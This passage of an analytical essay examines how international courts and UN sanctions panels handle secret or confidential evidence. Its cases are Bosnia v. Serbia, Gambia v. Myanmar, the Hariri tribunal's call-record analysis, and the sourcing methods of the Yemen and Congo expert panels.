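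Marko Milanovic, an international lawyer, compares this standard with the criminal one in the second part of *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). He thinks the court avoided the words "beyond a reasonable doubt" because they belong to criminal trials, but that the two standards were indistinguishable in practice.

Genocide also requires an intent to destroy a protected group, in whole or in part. Few governments write such an intent down, so applicants usually ask judges to infer it from a pattern of conduct. The ICJ does so only if genocidal intent is the only reasonable inference from that conduct. Martin (2026) notes in *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)* that Bosnia met the court's requirements only for the massacre at Srebrenica, and that Croatia, which brought its own case against Serbia, did not meet them at all. Inferring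 intent from conduct is different from the adverse inference that Bosnia wanted the court to draw from the redactions, but a court with such a strict test for the first is unlikely to speculate freely about the contents of redacted passages.

The judges found that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica in July 1995. For the court to hold Serbia responsible for committing it, Bosnia had to prove either that those forces were so completely dependent on Belgrade that the law should treat them as part of the Serbian state, or that Belgrade had given instructions for the operation or exercised effective control over it. The court held by 13 votes to two that Serbia had not committed genocide, and by 11 to four that it had not been complicit. But it found that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide and to punish those responsible.

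### The dissent and the Corfu Channel case

Awn Al-Khasawneh, the court's vice-president, was one of the two judges who would have held Serbia responsible for genocide. In *Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Al-Khasawneh*, he considered the evidence of Serbia's involvement "massive and compelling" even without the sealed passages. But he thought the court should have required unedited copies of the council's records and, if Serbia did not supply them, allowed Bosnia a "more liberal recourse to inference". He expected the records to help clarify intent and attribution, the two points Bosnia was struggling to prove, and did not think the many other documents available made up for their absence. Ahmed Mahiou, the judge appointed by Bosnia, also objected to how the court had handled the request.

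Al-Khasawneh took the idea of freer inference from the ICJ's 1949 *Corfu Channel* judgment. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. The court reasoned that because a state has exclusive control of its territory, the victim of an act there often cannot get direct proof. It held that such a victim may rely more freely on inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence, provided they leave no room for reasonable doubt.

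Albania had been watching the channel closely, and naval experts appointed by the court visited the coast and concluded that lookouts there would have seen anyone laying the mines. The court concluded from this that Albania had known about the minefield and held that it should have warned the ships, but did not find that Albania had laid the mines.

In the same case, Britain refused to give the court the naval orders issued to its ships, citing naval secrecy. The court had asked for them because Albania said the voyage had been a hostile mission and not an innocent passage. The judges wrote that they could not draw from the refusal "any conclusions differing from those to which the actual events gave rise". They looked at how the ships had behaved and decided that the passage was lawful. They also had other documents, including an Admiralty telegram, which showed that one purpose of the voyage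 was to test Albania's attitude.

*Corfu Channel* therefore supports Al-Khasawneh less directly than the phrase he borrowed suggests. The court allowed freer inference because Albania controlled the place where the mines were, but it drew no inference from Britain's refusal to produce a document. A defender of the 2007 majority could add that Srebrenica is in Bosnia, not Serbia, but Bosnia could prove what had happened there without help. It needed to prove what leaders in Belgrade had decided, and Serbia controlled those records as completely as Albania had controlled its coast. The court's 1949 reasoning applies well to a closed archive, even though the judges did not apply it to one.

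There were better arguments against drawing an adverse inference than the one the majority gave. Even if the judges had assumed that the redacted words would hurt Serbia, they would still have had to decide whether those words recorded a payment to Bosnian Serb officers, a warning about a massacre or an order to carry one out. Only an order would clearly have made the killings attributable to Serbia. Assuming the worst because Serbia withheld the text would also have been hard to reconcile with a standard of proof that requires judges to be fully convinced.

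These are good reasons not to infer that Serbia had ordered genocide, but they do not explain why the court declined to ask for the documents. A request would have taken little effort, and the court could have weighed any refusal afterwards. In practice, though, the ICJ had no established procedure like the one the ICTY's appeal judges had suggested in 1997, under which one judge could read a secret file alone. The ICJ might have had to design such a procedure in the middle of the case, or ask Serbia to give its most sensitive records directly to its opponent.

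### What the records showed

The judges in the Milošević trial could have made findings from the complete records, but his death ended the trial while the ICJ's hearings were under way. Much of what the council discussed became public through the trial of Momčilo Perišić, who was chief of staff of the Yugoslav army from 1993 to 1998. The judges in that case drew heavily on the council's minutes and stenographic notes in their judgment of September 2011.

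In the records the trial judges cited, members of the council discussed at length how to supply Serb forces in Bosnia and Croatia and how to pay the Yugoslav officers serving with them. In late 1993, on Perišić's proposal, the federation created special personnel centres to administer these officers. The centres regularised the officers' position and helped conceal the federation's involvement. The judges convicted Perišić of aiding and abetting crimes in Sarajevo and Srebrenica, among others, and sentenced him to 27 years in prison.

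In February 2013 the ICTY's appeal judges acquitted Perišić. They accepted that the council had adopted a policy of supporting the Bosnian Serb army and that he had carried it out, but found that the evidence showed support for the army's general war effort rather than aid specifically directed at its crimes. Other appeal judges at the ICTY later rejected the requirement of specific direction, so the acquittal does not reliably show whether Perišić would have been guilty under the tribunal's later law. It is more useful as a reading of the records, in which neither bench identified a passage where the council planned or ordered the killings at Srebrenica.

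The full records would probably not have changed the ICJ's decision that Serbia did not commit genocide. In 2007 the court already knew that Belgrade had paid Bosnian Serb officers and supplied their army. It considered the personnel centre for officers serving in Bosnia, but found no conclusive proof that Ratko Mladić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb army, was registered there. The full records might have settled that point, but the judges added that being paid by Belgrade would not on its own have made him an organ of the Serbian state.

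It is harder to be confident about the result on complicity. The court was not convinced that Belgrade had supplied aid knowing that Bosnian Serb forces intended genocide, partly because Bosnia had not proved that anyone told the Belgrade authorities when the forces decided to kill the men of Srebrenica. A few words in the minutes showing such knowledge could have mattered a great deal, but the passages discussed in the Perišić case do not appear to contain any.

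The records would also have carried more weight under the test Al-Khasawneh preferred. He wanted to attribute the crimes to Serbia if it had "overall control" of the Bosnian Serb forces, which a state can have by financing, equipping and helping to plan the operations of an armed group. Minutes about pay and supplies are good evidence of that kind of control, but poor evidence that Belgrade directed a particular massacre, which the majority wanted proved.

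Bosnia never got a ruling on the question. The ICJ can revise a judgment if a party discovers a decisive new fact, but the party must apply within ten years of the judgment. Bosnia's former agent at the court filed an application days before the deadline in February 2017. The court took no action because Bosnia's three-member presidency had not authorised the application.

### The conviction of Florence Hartmann

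Florence Hartmann, a French journalist, had been Del Ponte's spokeswoman until 2006. In a book published in September 2007 and an article in January 2008, she described two confidential rulings that the ICTY's appeal judges had made about the records, in September 2005 and April 2006. She argued that by protecting the documents, the judges had helped Serbia avoid responsibility at the ICJ. She did not publish the sealed passages.

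The tribunal charged her with contempt. Her lawyers said that much of the information was already public, some of it through the tribunal's own decisions, and that people had a right to discuss how the court had handled evidence of genocide. The trial judges found that she had gone beyond the public record by revealing the appeal judges' legal reasoning. They also thought such disclosures could make states less willing to give the tribunal evidence. In September 2009 they convicted her and fined her €7,000.

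Hartmann lost her appeal in July 2011. The tribunal found that she had not paid the fine and replaced it with seven days in prison, but France refused to hand her over. In March 2016 guards detained her outside the tribunal, where she had come for the verdict on Radovan Karadžić, and she spent five days in its detention unit.

The judges reasonably argued that a court cannot let each person with access to a confidential order decide whether to respect it. Their concern about states is less persuasive, because Hartmann had disclosed the tribunal's reasoning, not the minutes that Belgrade wanted to hide. In the dispute over Wesley Clark's testimony, the appeal judges had published their interpretation of Rule 70 without naming the government involved. Redacted rulings on the council's records could likewise have protected the sensitive facts while letting Bosnia and the public see why the tribunal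 had accepted Serbia's request.

### The Gambia v. Myanmar

The ICJ returned to these questions in a case The Gambia brought in 2019 over Myanmar's treatment of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. On 19 November 2026 the court held that Myanmar had committed genocide in 2017. *The Court Has Now Opened the Door* (Becker and Trapp, 2026) describes the ruling as the first in which the ICJ held a state directly responsible for committing genocide. Six months earlier, *From Fact-Finding to Fact-Proving at the ICJ* (Opinio Juris, 2026) had called the court's evidentiary rules "structurally designed to make genocide findings institutionally rare".

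The majority again required fully conclusive evidence, although Judge Hilary Charlesworth had invited the court to reconsider that standard of proof. It also kept the rule that genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference from the facts, but clarified that a state can have other aims alongside genocidal intent. Soldiers may want to drive a group out and also to destroy it, so evidence of the first aim does not rule out the second.

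Myanmar had argued that The Gambia had to rule out every other reasonable explanation, and that Myanmar did not have to prove one. Just Security agreed that Myanmar had no legal burden to produce evidence of a different intent, but considered Myanmar's wider argument mistaken. *The Only Reasonable Inference* (Klamberg, 2026) says the judges agreed that genocidal intent need not be the only intent, but disagreed about which inferences the evidence allowed. They divided nine to six. *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, an unofficial guide to the judgment, reports that the six dissenters thought forced displacement and collective punishment were each a reasonable explanation for what Myanmar's forces did.

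Much of the evidence came from two UN bodies, a fact-finding mission and the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), which collects evidence for use in court. At the hearings in January 2026, Myanmar's lead counsel, Christopher Staker, said that the mission's reports and witness statements fell below the court's standard. CNI Myanmar's *Myanmar argues Gambia's statements do not meet evidentiary standards* (2026) reports his complaint that the IIMM had supplied only 42 relevant witness statements and that The Gambia had relied on just 12 of them.

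According to Milanovic, the court was somewhat cautious about the fact-finding mission, which had asked only whether there were "reasonable grounds to believe" an allegation. But it found the mission's methods rigorous and its work on the whole more credible than similar sources in earlier cases. It gave considerable weight to the IIMM's reports because that body worked to the criminal standard. UN evidence helped The Gambia to prove its case, but the judges had to decide for themselves whether it was conclusive.

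The Standard's *Gambia accuses Myanmar of hiding genocide evidence* (2026) reports that The Gambia's lawyers also complained about missing evidence, accusing Myanmar's military of destroying it to conceal the scale of the killings. In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the International Court of Justice devotes four paragraphs to Myanmar's "non-co-operation" in its discussion of how it weighed the evidence. However, the factors it lists for inferring intent concern Myanmar's conduct rather than its non-co-operation, and include discriminatory laws, hate speech, the burning of Rohingya villages, sexual violence and attacks on children.

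In the first part of his analysis, also for EJIL: Talk!, Milanovic concludes that the court assessed the evidence much more flexibly than it had in the Bosnian and Croatian cases. He sees some truth in the dissenters' complaint that the majority kept the old tests in form but weakened them in practice, but he considers the majority's approach legitimate on the whole.

A more flexible court might have been readier to infer intent from what Bosnian Serb forces did across Bosnia, but it is less clear that this would have helped Bosnia with the council's records. Myanmar's own army carried out the operations against the Rohingya, so survivors who described its soldiers' actions were describing acts of the state. Survivors of Srebrenica could describe the killings in just as much detail, but they could not say what Milošević and the other council members had known or agreed in Belgrade.

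## Telephone records supplied by Lebanon to the Hariri tribunal

The Special Tribunal for Lebanon convicted three men over the assassination of former prime minister Rafik Hariri, based mostly on telephone records. Lebanese phone companies had kept the records to bill their customers, so producing them in court exposed no spying methods. The defence had the same data and could check the prosecution's analysis. The trial and appeal judges still disagreed about what the data proved.

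A bomb near the St Georges Hotel in Beirut killed Hariri and 21 other people on 14 February 2005 and injured at least 226. Callers then told Al-Jazeera and Reuters about a video left in a tree, in which a Palestinian man, Ahmad Abu Adass, claimed to have carried out the attack for a fundamentalist group. The group did not exist, and Abu Adass was not the bomber. He had disappeared from his home four weeks earlier.

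Prosecutors charged five men. They alleged that Salim Ayyash ran the surveillance and the killing, and that Hassan Merhi, Hussein Oneissi and Assad Sabra arranged the false claim of responsibility. They said Mustafa Badreddine of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement and political party, was above the other four. Lebanon never managed to arrest any of them, and the tribunal began trying them in their absence in January 2014.

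### What the records contained

A call data record lists the two numbers, the date, time and length of the call, and the handset's unique serial number. It also lists the cells (the areas served by particular antennas) that the phone used at the start and end of the call. It does not record what the callers said. According to the Special Tribunal for Lebanon's appeal ruling on these records (2015), the prosecution held data on every mobile call and text message in Lebanon between 2003 and 2010. The prosecution also had the text of messages that the phone companies had stored, but the ruling did not deal with that material.

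A UN investigation commission first obtained the records from Lebanon's three telecoms companies, Ogero, MTC and Alfa, either directly or through the Lebanese authorities. The Security Council had created the commission in April 2005, at Lebanon's request, to help those authorities investigate the bombing. The tribunal's prosecutor later obtained records in the same way.

The raw data consisted of billions of entries in long strings of numbers and symbols. Leiden Guidelines' *Call Data Records*, a guide to using digital evidence in court, notes that the trial judges declined to admit the data in this form. Prosecutors instead extracted the records of particular phones into readable "call sequence tables". The judges would not rule on the tables until at least one witness had explained how the companies collected and stored the data and how the prosecutors made the tables. They later admitted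 tables for five colour-coded groups of phones, and WorldCourts lists their refusal in December 2016 to let the defence appeal.

A table of calls can mislead by leaving some out, but a defence expert with access to the underlying records could run the same search and check whether any were missing. Tampering would also have been hard to hide, since a call between customers of two companies should appear in both companies' records.

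### From a phone to a person

The prosecution's reasoning went roughly as follows:

1. **Find phones that belong together.** Most people ring relatives, colleagues and shops. Phones whose users ring only one another stand out, especially if they all go in and out of use together. Prosecutors called these closed networks red, green, blue and yellow. A looser group, the purple phones, was the one they connected with the false claim.
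2. **Work out where the phones were.** The cells a phone uses show roughly where it is. Prosecutors compared them with Hariri's own movements to see which phones had been following him.
3. **Identify the user.** Someone who carries a secret phone usually carries a personal one too. If the two keep using cells in the same area at about the same time, and are never far apart, the same person is probably carrying both. Prosecutors could then identify the owner of the personal phone from evidence such as the people he called.

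The user of a secret phone can sometimes be identified by finding a personal phone that made the same journeys. If a secret phone is in south Beirut in the morning, in Tripoli at noon and back at night, thousands of personal phones are in south Beirut that morning, but far fewer make the trip. After several such journeys, only one personal phone may still match. In December 2017 the judges admitted an expert report that used this kind of analysis to argue that one person had carried Green 071, Purple 231 and a third phone, the "Grey Phone".

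The first step is the most secure because it needs only the records. The last is the weakest, because the phones of two brothers who live and work together would leave almost the same trail, and an absent defendant cannot tell his lawyers who borrowed his phone. ILA Reporter notes that the trial judges considered reliable GPS data the best way to attribute several phones to one user. Without it, cell data could show only the general area a phone was in.

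### Whether investigators could take everyone's records

Oneissi's lawyers argued that a judge or another independent body should have approved the transfer in advance. The data covered the whole population, almost none of whom were suspected of anything. The tribunal's rules excluded evidence obtained in violation of international human rights standards, so if the lawyers were right, the prosecution could lose most of its case.

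The trial judges rejected the argument in May 2015, and the appeal judges rejected it in July. The appeal judges held that the Security Council had given the commission and the prosecutor wide powers to collect evidence, without requiring them to ask a judge first. The Council had told the commission to take Lebanese law into account, but that did not bind the commission to follow it.

The majority found a "compelling case" that the right to privacy protects call data, which can reveal a person's habits, movements and friendships. They thought a judge's approval was normally desirable but only one possible safeguard. They considered this transfer proportionate because private companies had collected the data for ordinary business reasons, the investigators wanted it for specific crimes that had already happened, and only people working on the case could see it.

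Judge Ralph Riachy agreed with the result but called the reasoning contradictory. If privacy law protected the records, he wrote, a 1959 Lebanese decree required a written warrant, and the transfer was illegal. He avoided that conclusion by holding that these records were not private, because the prosecution's case focused on the phones of the alleged attackers. This distinction is hard to accept because the companies had handed over everyone's records.

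Judge David Baragwanath dissented. He pointed out that the judges had no evidence about why investigators took seven and a half years of data instead of making a narrower request, how they searched it, or how far they protected people's privacy. He would have sent the case back to the trial judges to find out.

Baragwanath was right that the majority could not properly judge proportionality without these facts. Investigators have good reason to collect data on people who are not suspects, because they cannot show that a network is closed, or find a phone that no one yet suspects, from suspects' records alone. That would justify taking the whole country's records for the months around the attack, but it does much less to explain why investigators needed records from as late as 2010.

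### One conviction and three acquittals

The trial judges gave their verdict on 18 August 2020, after considering 297 witnesses and 3,135 exhibits, according to ASIL. Opinio Juris' *The Special Tribunal for Lebanon* (2020) reports that the investigation and proceedings had by then lasted 15 years, at an estimated cost of more than $970 million.

Meijknecht (2020), in *Hague Case Law*, describes months of surveillance of Hariri's convoy before the attack. The judges found that Ayyash had used one of the red phones, and so accepted every step of the prosecution's reasoning in his case. They unanimously convicted him on all five counts and later sentenced him to five concurrent life terms.

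His lawyers tried to appeal, but in March 2021 a majority of the appeal judges ruled that lawyers could not appeal for a convicted man who had never appeared before the tribunal. As a result, no other judges reviewed the evidence that the phones were his.

The case against each of the other three men failed at a different point:

- **Sabra.** The judges were not satisfied that he was the user of Purple 018, the phone that prosecutors attributed to him.
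- **Merhi.** They accepted that he had used Purple 231, but not that he had also used Green 071. That phone would have put him in the same secret network as Ayyash and Badreddine.
- **Oneissi.** They accepted that one of the purple phones was his, but doubted that cell data could show where he was on the afternoon of the bombing, when the callers were claiming responsibility.

The judges also doubted that the three men's alleged conduct amounted to the crimes charged. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that the judges called the phone evidence "completely circumstantial" and "too remote". They reasoned that even if the men had helped with the false claim, they would not necessarily have known that it was connected to an assassination.

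The appeal judges had ended Badreddine's case in July 2016, after reports that he had died in an explosion in Syria. The trial judges still considered the evidence about him and found it insufficient to link him to the attack.

### Why two of the acquittals fell

Prosecutors appealed against the acquittals of Merhi and Oneissi, but not Sabra's. The appeal judges could replace a finding of fact only if no reasonable court could have made it and it had caused a miscarriage of justice. In the Special Tribunal for Lebanon's *Appeal Judgment* (10 March 2022), they found several such errors in how the trial judges had read the phone data.

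The first error was the trial judges' miscount of how often Green 071 used a cell called SFEIR3, which bore on who was carrying the phone. The appeal judges considered the phone's usual locations, its movements alongside Merhi's other phones and the people he was in touch with, and held that he was the user.

The second concerned the maps that show which cell should provide the best signal in each place. The trial judges had misunderstood an estimate that these maps were 60 to 70% accurate, so they assumed that Oneissi and the user of Purple 018 could have been almost anywhere in an area that was much too large.

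The third concerned the Alfa network, which was congested on the day of the bombing. When a cell is full, the network can pass a call to a neighbouring cell, which makes the phone appear to be somewhere it is not. The trial judges thought this made the cell data from after the attack unreliable, but the appeal judges disagreed.

The appeal judges then considered the purple phones together. The phones had been active in the same part of Beirut between 29 December 2004 and 7 January 2005, shortly before Abu Adass disappeared. The judges also relied on the phones' movements on the afternoon of the attack and on their users having discarded them at the same time afterwards. They concluded that Merhi had coordinated Oneissi and the user of Purple 018 in preparing and spreading the false claim. They convicted Merhi and Oneissi and sentenced them to life imprisonment in June 2022.

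Because the records were available, the appeal judges could check the trial judges' count 17 years after the calls. They could not have done this if a government had supplied only a summary of its analysts' belief that the phone was Merhi's. The trial judges had been left with a reasonable doubt, but the appeal judges, using the same records, decided that no reasonable court could have had one.

The reversal also rested on more than the phone data. The appeal judges held that the trial judges had misunderstood the law by requiring proof that the two men knew Hariri was the target. Their finding that the green phones were a Hezbollah network relied partly on statements by Wissam al-Hassan, a Lebanese intelligence chief killed by a car bomb in 2012. Defence lawyers could never question him. The appeal judges held that other evidence corroborated his account, but nobody could test how he had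 learned what he said.

Merhi and Oneissi were entitled to a retrial if they ever appeared. The tribunal has since closed, so it is unclear who would hold one.

### What the tribunal's rules did with secrets

The Special Tribunal for Lebanon's *Rules of Procedure and Evidence* (2009), as amended in 2012, include a separate rule for information supplied in confidence, Rule 118, which was modelled on the ICTY's Rule 70. Both rules required the provider's consent for disclosure, but Rule 118 covered any confidential information that affected a state's security interests, not just information that prosecutors had used solely as a lead.

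If Norland had given this tribunal's prosecutor its recording of the general telling his officers to let the villagers leave, the prosecutor would have had to ask Norland for permission to disclose it, or at least to give the defence a substitute such as a summary. If Norland refused both, the prosecutor would have had to tell the pre-trial judge, who prepared cases but did not sit at trial. The prosecutor could say that exculpatory information existed and suggest ways to make up for withholding it, but could not show the judge the recording or say where it came from.

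The judge could then order any remedy that seemed appropriate, even the withdrawal of charges, but had to choose it without knowing exactly what the accused had lost. Any appeal judges would not have known either.

The Special Tribunal for Lebanon adopted these rules in March 2009, five months after the ICC's appeal judges had criticised a prosecutor for promising to keep documents from the court. The tribunal's president, Antonio Cassese, had also presided over the 1997 ICTY appeal that proposed letting a judge read a state's secret files. The tribunal's *Rules of Procedure and Evidence Explanatory Memorandum* (2009) states that the rules were meant to encourage countries with no duty to cooperate to hand over sensitive information, which is probably part of the reason for the change.

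Rule 119 offered a partial remedy. The tribunal's president could appoint a "special counsel" from outside the prosecution to read the secret material and advise the pre-trial judge on how to protect the accused. But the president had to choose from a list of people the provider had approved, and the special counsel had to consult the prosecutor, not the defence. Defence lawyers could ask for a special counsel, but they might not have known there was a reason to, because the prosecutor could notify the judge privately.

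If the prosecutor had obtained information without promising confidentiality, but disclosing it might harm a state's security, he could ask the judge to excuse him from disclosure in a closed hearing without the defence. If no other measure could keep the trial fair, he had to either disclose the material or amend or drop the related charges.

Intelligence officers could also testify anonymously. Both sides would submit written questions to the pre-trial judge, who would question the witness alone and then give an opinion on whether the witness was truthful. A conviction could not rest solely or decisively on an anonymous statement, a limit that Cassese's memorandum calls a "fundamental safeguard".

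The phone records needed none of these protections because their source was known, witnesses could explain how the companies had produced them, and the defence could look for mistakes. A document was not admissible just because people could read it. In the Special Tribunal for Lebanon's *Decision on the Admissibility of Documents Published on the Wikileaks Website* (2015), the trial judges refused to admit American diplomatic cables that the defence wanted to use. Anyone could read the cables online, but the United States had never acknowledged them as its own, and the defence had not shown that they were authentic and accurate.

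## How UN sanctions panels choose and check their sources

A UN sanctions panel has about five experts, often has well under a year to investigate, and cannot compel anyone to answer its questions. It can still accuse a government or a businessman by name in a public report. *UN Panel of Experts presents annual Libya sanctions report* (Lester, 2026) lists five states that the Libya panel found in breach of the arms embargo (Belarus, Egypt, Italy, Pakistan and Türkiye) and three people it held personally responsible. The main common standards for how much support such an accusation needs are recommendations from 2006, which each panel applies in its own way.

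### Appointment, deadlines and access

A Security Council resolution sets each panel's mandate, which is usually to find out who is breaking the sanctions and recommend a response. UN officials propose candidates for the panel, the sanctions committee considers them and the Secretary-General appoints them. Delays in this process leave the panel less time to investigate.

The *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Yemen* (2025) shows how delays can limit a panel's work. Four members started on 1 April 2025, three and a half months after the previous mandate had expired, and the report was due by 15 October. The arms expert did not start until 3 October, the day the committee considered the finished report. As a result, the report has no detailed analysis of arms, although Yemen's government had seized 750 tons of illicit weapons and equipment that June.

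The UN Group of Experts on the Democratic Republic of the Congo had even less time. According to its *Midterm report of the Group of Experts* (2025), the Council extended its mandate on 30 June 2025, but the Secretary-General appointed five of the experts only on 29 August and had still not filled the humanitarian post when they wrote the report. They stopped investigating on 10 November, after one week-long visit to the country. Because of the delays, they concentrated on a single conflict. They did, however, inherit the previous group's files and contacts, as each group does.

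The United Nations' *Unanimously Adopting Resolution 2825 (2026), Security Council Extends Sanctions Regime* (2026) reports that the Council called on states that year to give the Congo group safe access to people, documents and sites. But many states do not reply to panels' letters. By 15 August 2025 the Yemen panel had sent 77 letters to 29 states and was waiting for answers to 48. Yemen's government had not answered 10 of its 15 letters, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had each not answered four of five. France and China had answered neither of the two letters each received, while Iran and Russia had answered both of theirs. The panel's table gives the number of replies but not how useful they were.

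Panels can get some evidence without a government's help. The Yemen panel uses commercial databases of ship and aircraft movements, mobile phone records, and satellite images that the UN buys from private companies. To examine seized weapons, however, its experts depend on whoever seized them. In July 2025 they inspected equipment that the Yemeni government had captured. The Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of the country, did not let them into Houthi territory, so the physical evidence they saw came from only one side of the war.

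### The standards of 2006

Panels usually cite UN document S/2006/997 for their methods. This *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2006) contains a report by an informal working group that the Council set up in 2000 under pressure from its elected members. According to Security Council Report's *Sanctions Implementation* (2007), the group went more than five years without reaching agreement, largely because of the positions of various permanent members. In 2006 the group adopted methodological standards for panels, along with recommendations on designing sanctions and running committees.

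The Yemen panel says it emphasises transparency, objectivity, documentary evidence, corroboration from independent and verifiable sources, and an opportunity to reply. The Congo group cites "pages 17-32" of the document for its practice of checking each claim against several kinds of source. The document is only 15 pages long, so the group evidently means paragraphs. Panels work out many of the details themselves, including how many sources are enough.

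The UN Security Council did not make the standards binding. In *Resolution 1732 (2006)*, it "takes note with interest" of them and asks its subsidiary bodies, which include the panels, to take note as well. It uses the stronger word "decides" only to declare that the working group has finished developing "general recommendations". A panel that ignored the standards would not breach this resolution, and a company harmed as a result could not use the resolution to enforce them. The Council can refer to the standards again in a particular panel's mandate. The Yemen panel cites a 2021 resolution as its reason for paying particular attention to paragraphs 21 to 23.

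### How the Yemen and Congo panels apply them

The UN Panel of Experts on Yemen sets a minimum number of sources for some kinds of incident. Before it reports on an attack with explosives, it wants at least three items from a list of ten. The list includes two eyewitnesses or victims, death certificates, satellite images, photographs of the damage, and another party that has independently investigated the attack. The panel collects photographs from at least two unrelated sources, and can often tell who carried out an air strike from the crater or weapon fragments.

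Readers can check a report against this rule, but the three items do not always come from three independent sources. A single organisation could supply two of them, because the panel lists outside investigators and their reports as separate items. The panel also relaxes the rule where evidence is hard to get. For example, it accepts detainees' testimony as initial evidence of torture without a medical report, because detainees often cannot see a doctor.

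The UN Group of Experts on the Democratic Republic of the Congo looks for "multiple, independent, and credible sources" but sets no minimum number. It gives most weight to people who saw or took part in events. At least two experts attend each conversation and take notes independently. The group also searches systematically for information that might excuse or clear the accused, which the Yemen panel's published method does not mention.

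Since January 2025, the rebel alliance AFC/M23 has barred the Congo group from Goma and other territory it controls. The experts therefore interview people who have fled, speak to others remotely after checking their identity, and use satellite images. They compared these images and photographs with NASA fire-detection data to corroborate reports that the rebels and the Rwandan army had burned civilian buildings. They focus on patterns of abuse, which they illustrate with individual cases they can verify, and acknowledge that they have probably underreported the violence.

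The Yemen panel gives two conflicting standards of proof. In describing its method, it requires "reasonable grounds to believe" that an incident happened as described and, based on several corroborating sources, that the identified perpetrator was responsible. In the next sentence, it gives the standard as "beyond a reasonable doubt", which is much stricter. A court that wanted to use the report would need to know which standard the panel had applied, as the International Court of Justice did when it weighed the UN evidence against Myanmar. The Congo group says it keeps "a high evidentiary threshold" for individual incidents but does not define it.

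The Yemen panel also accepts officials' statements in their own media as fact unless something contradicts them. This is risky in a war, where both sides have reasons to exaggerate. In practice the panel was more careful, attributing a claim of more than 1,679 attacks to the Houthi leader who made it and giving its own count of at least 25 verified attacks on merchant ships since September 2024.

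If the Yemen experts disagree, a majority can approve the text of a report, but they recommend sanctions against a person or group only if they are unanimous.

The Yemen panel also has the more detailed rules on the right of reply. It says giving people a chance to respond "should be the norm", because being named in a public report can harm them. It may deny them that chance if a warning would let someone move assets, endanger sources or experts, cut the panel off from vital sources, or seriously obstruct humanitarian work. It may also do so for any other reason it can show to be reasonable, so the exception could be wide. Even when it offers a chance to reply, it may withhold details, such as the location of an attack, if they could expose a witness.

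The Congo group's method includes statements by alleged violators among its sources but sets out no procedure for inviting such statements. An annex to its report does give AFC/M23's responses to allegations of pillage and environmental damage at a gold mine.

### Intelligence that a state gives in confidence

Neither panel has published a separate rule for secret intelligence from a state. The Yemen panel relies on its general rule for protecting sources, which appears in its method for investigating human rights abuses and breaches of the laws of war. The panel omits from its reports any information that might identify or endanger a source. If the Council or the committee needs that information, the panel deposits it with the UN Secretariat, where committee members can view it.

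Suppose Norland intercepts a call arranging an arms delivery by sea to a group under embargo, and tells a panel about it in confidence. The panel could look for the ship in commercial databases, ask the port for its records and report what it finds without mentioning the call. If it had to show the committee the intercept, it could use the deposit procedure. Norland might object, because every member of the Security Council sits on the committee and one of them might be friendly with the arms supplier. The supplier would have no right to see the material.

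In its footnotes, the Congo group attributes such material to "intelligence sources". On the rebels' forced recruitment, for example, it cites these alongside UN and humanitarian sources, civil society, the Congolese army, researchers and former recruits. The group does not say in the footnote whether the information came from an intelligence service or, if it did, which country's. If the intelligence came from Congo's government, it may not have been independent of the army's account, and both would have come from a party to the war. Using several kinds of source reduces this danger, but readers have to trust that the experts checked where each source got its information.

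Supplying intelligence to either panel is easier for a state than supplying it for a criminal trial, because the state does not have to let an official testify or let the accused see the original. But the state has less certainty about how its information will be used than under the Yugoslavia tribunal's Rule 70, because neither panel's published method promises to get the state's consent before using it.

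### A forced transfer to Rwanda

The Congo group's investigation of events in Goma in May 2025 shows how a panel can reach a finding about a place it cannot visit. AFC/M23 sent a large number of civilians to Rwanda and described this as the "voluntary return" of Rwandan nationals. Most were Hutus whom the rebels had driven from their villages in February. The UN Group of Experts on the Democratic Republic of the Congo concluded that the transfer was forced. Its main text draws on several kinds of source:

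- **The UN refugee agency, UNHCR.** The group cites it for the numbers. On 12 May the rebels rounded up more than 2,000 people from shelters and took them to a transit centre that UNHCR managed. Of these, 1,798 went on to Rwanda between 17 and 22 May. UNHCR was well placed to know, since its own staff were screening people at the centre.
- **The rebels' public account.** The group tested this against the conditions for a voluntary return. Most of the people had no chance to confirm or contest their nationality or to object. Armed men supervised the screening, and a rebel official threatened UNHCR staff to make them abandon it.
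- **Congolese officials, displaced Hutus and a social media post.** The group cites these for the wider suspicion that the rebels were deliberately changing who lived in the area. It had interviewed representatives of the displaced Hutus. Officials of a government at war with the rebels were hardly neutral, and the group reported this only as a concern.
- **A UN source and a confidential source who worked on refugee matters.** The group used them to assess returns after May. UNHCR had reported no more forced returns, but restrictions on its work prevented it from checking thoroughly.

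The group's confidence varied with the evidence. It stated firmly that the May transfer was coerced, but said it could not conclusively assess whether the later returns were free of coercion. The report's account of the coercion is harder to check than its numbers. The paragraph describing the threats and armed screening has no footnote, and the report refers readers to an annex for more detail. The main text doesn't show how much of that description came from UNHCR and how much from the people who were moved.

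### Accusation without a hearing

A strict corroboration rule does not guarantee that a panel's report is fair. *Due Process of Law* (Ricart 2008), a study of how these panels establish facts, examines the panel that investigated breaches of sanctions on UNITA, an Angolan rebel movement. In March 2000, that panel publicly accused several governments and named the serving presidents of Burkina Faso and Togo. It said it had used only information confirmed by more than one source it trusted. For political leaders, it required direct evidence backed by at least two other credible sources.

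The UN panel on sanctions against UNITA took much of its information from videotaped interviews with UNITA defectors, and Human Rights Watch complained that more than 15 hours of tape had not been fully transcribed. Alex Vines, a former member of the Liberia panel, said that the UNITA panel had left Zambia out of its report because it feared Angola might use the report as a pretext to invade. A rule about the number of sources cannot reveal such an omission. The body that replaced the panel promised to put allegations to the people concerned, but Ricart found no sign of their replies in its account of the air transport network that supplied UNITA.

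A panel on the plunder of Congo's natural resources caused a bigger dispute. Its first report, in April 2001, said the looting was linked to the war continuing. Its October 2002 report recommended travel bans and financial restrictions for some of those it named, and listed other companies as having broken international guidelines on business conduct. Council members heard complaints about the evidence, and some of those named threatened to sue. In January 2003, when the accusations were already public, the Council invited the named parties to respond and asked the panel to give them, on request, the documents linking them to the plunder.

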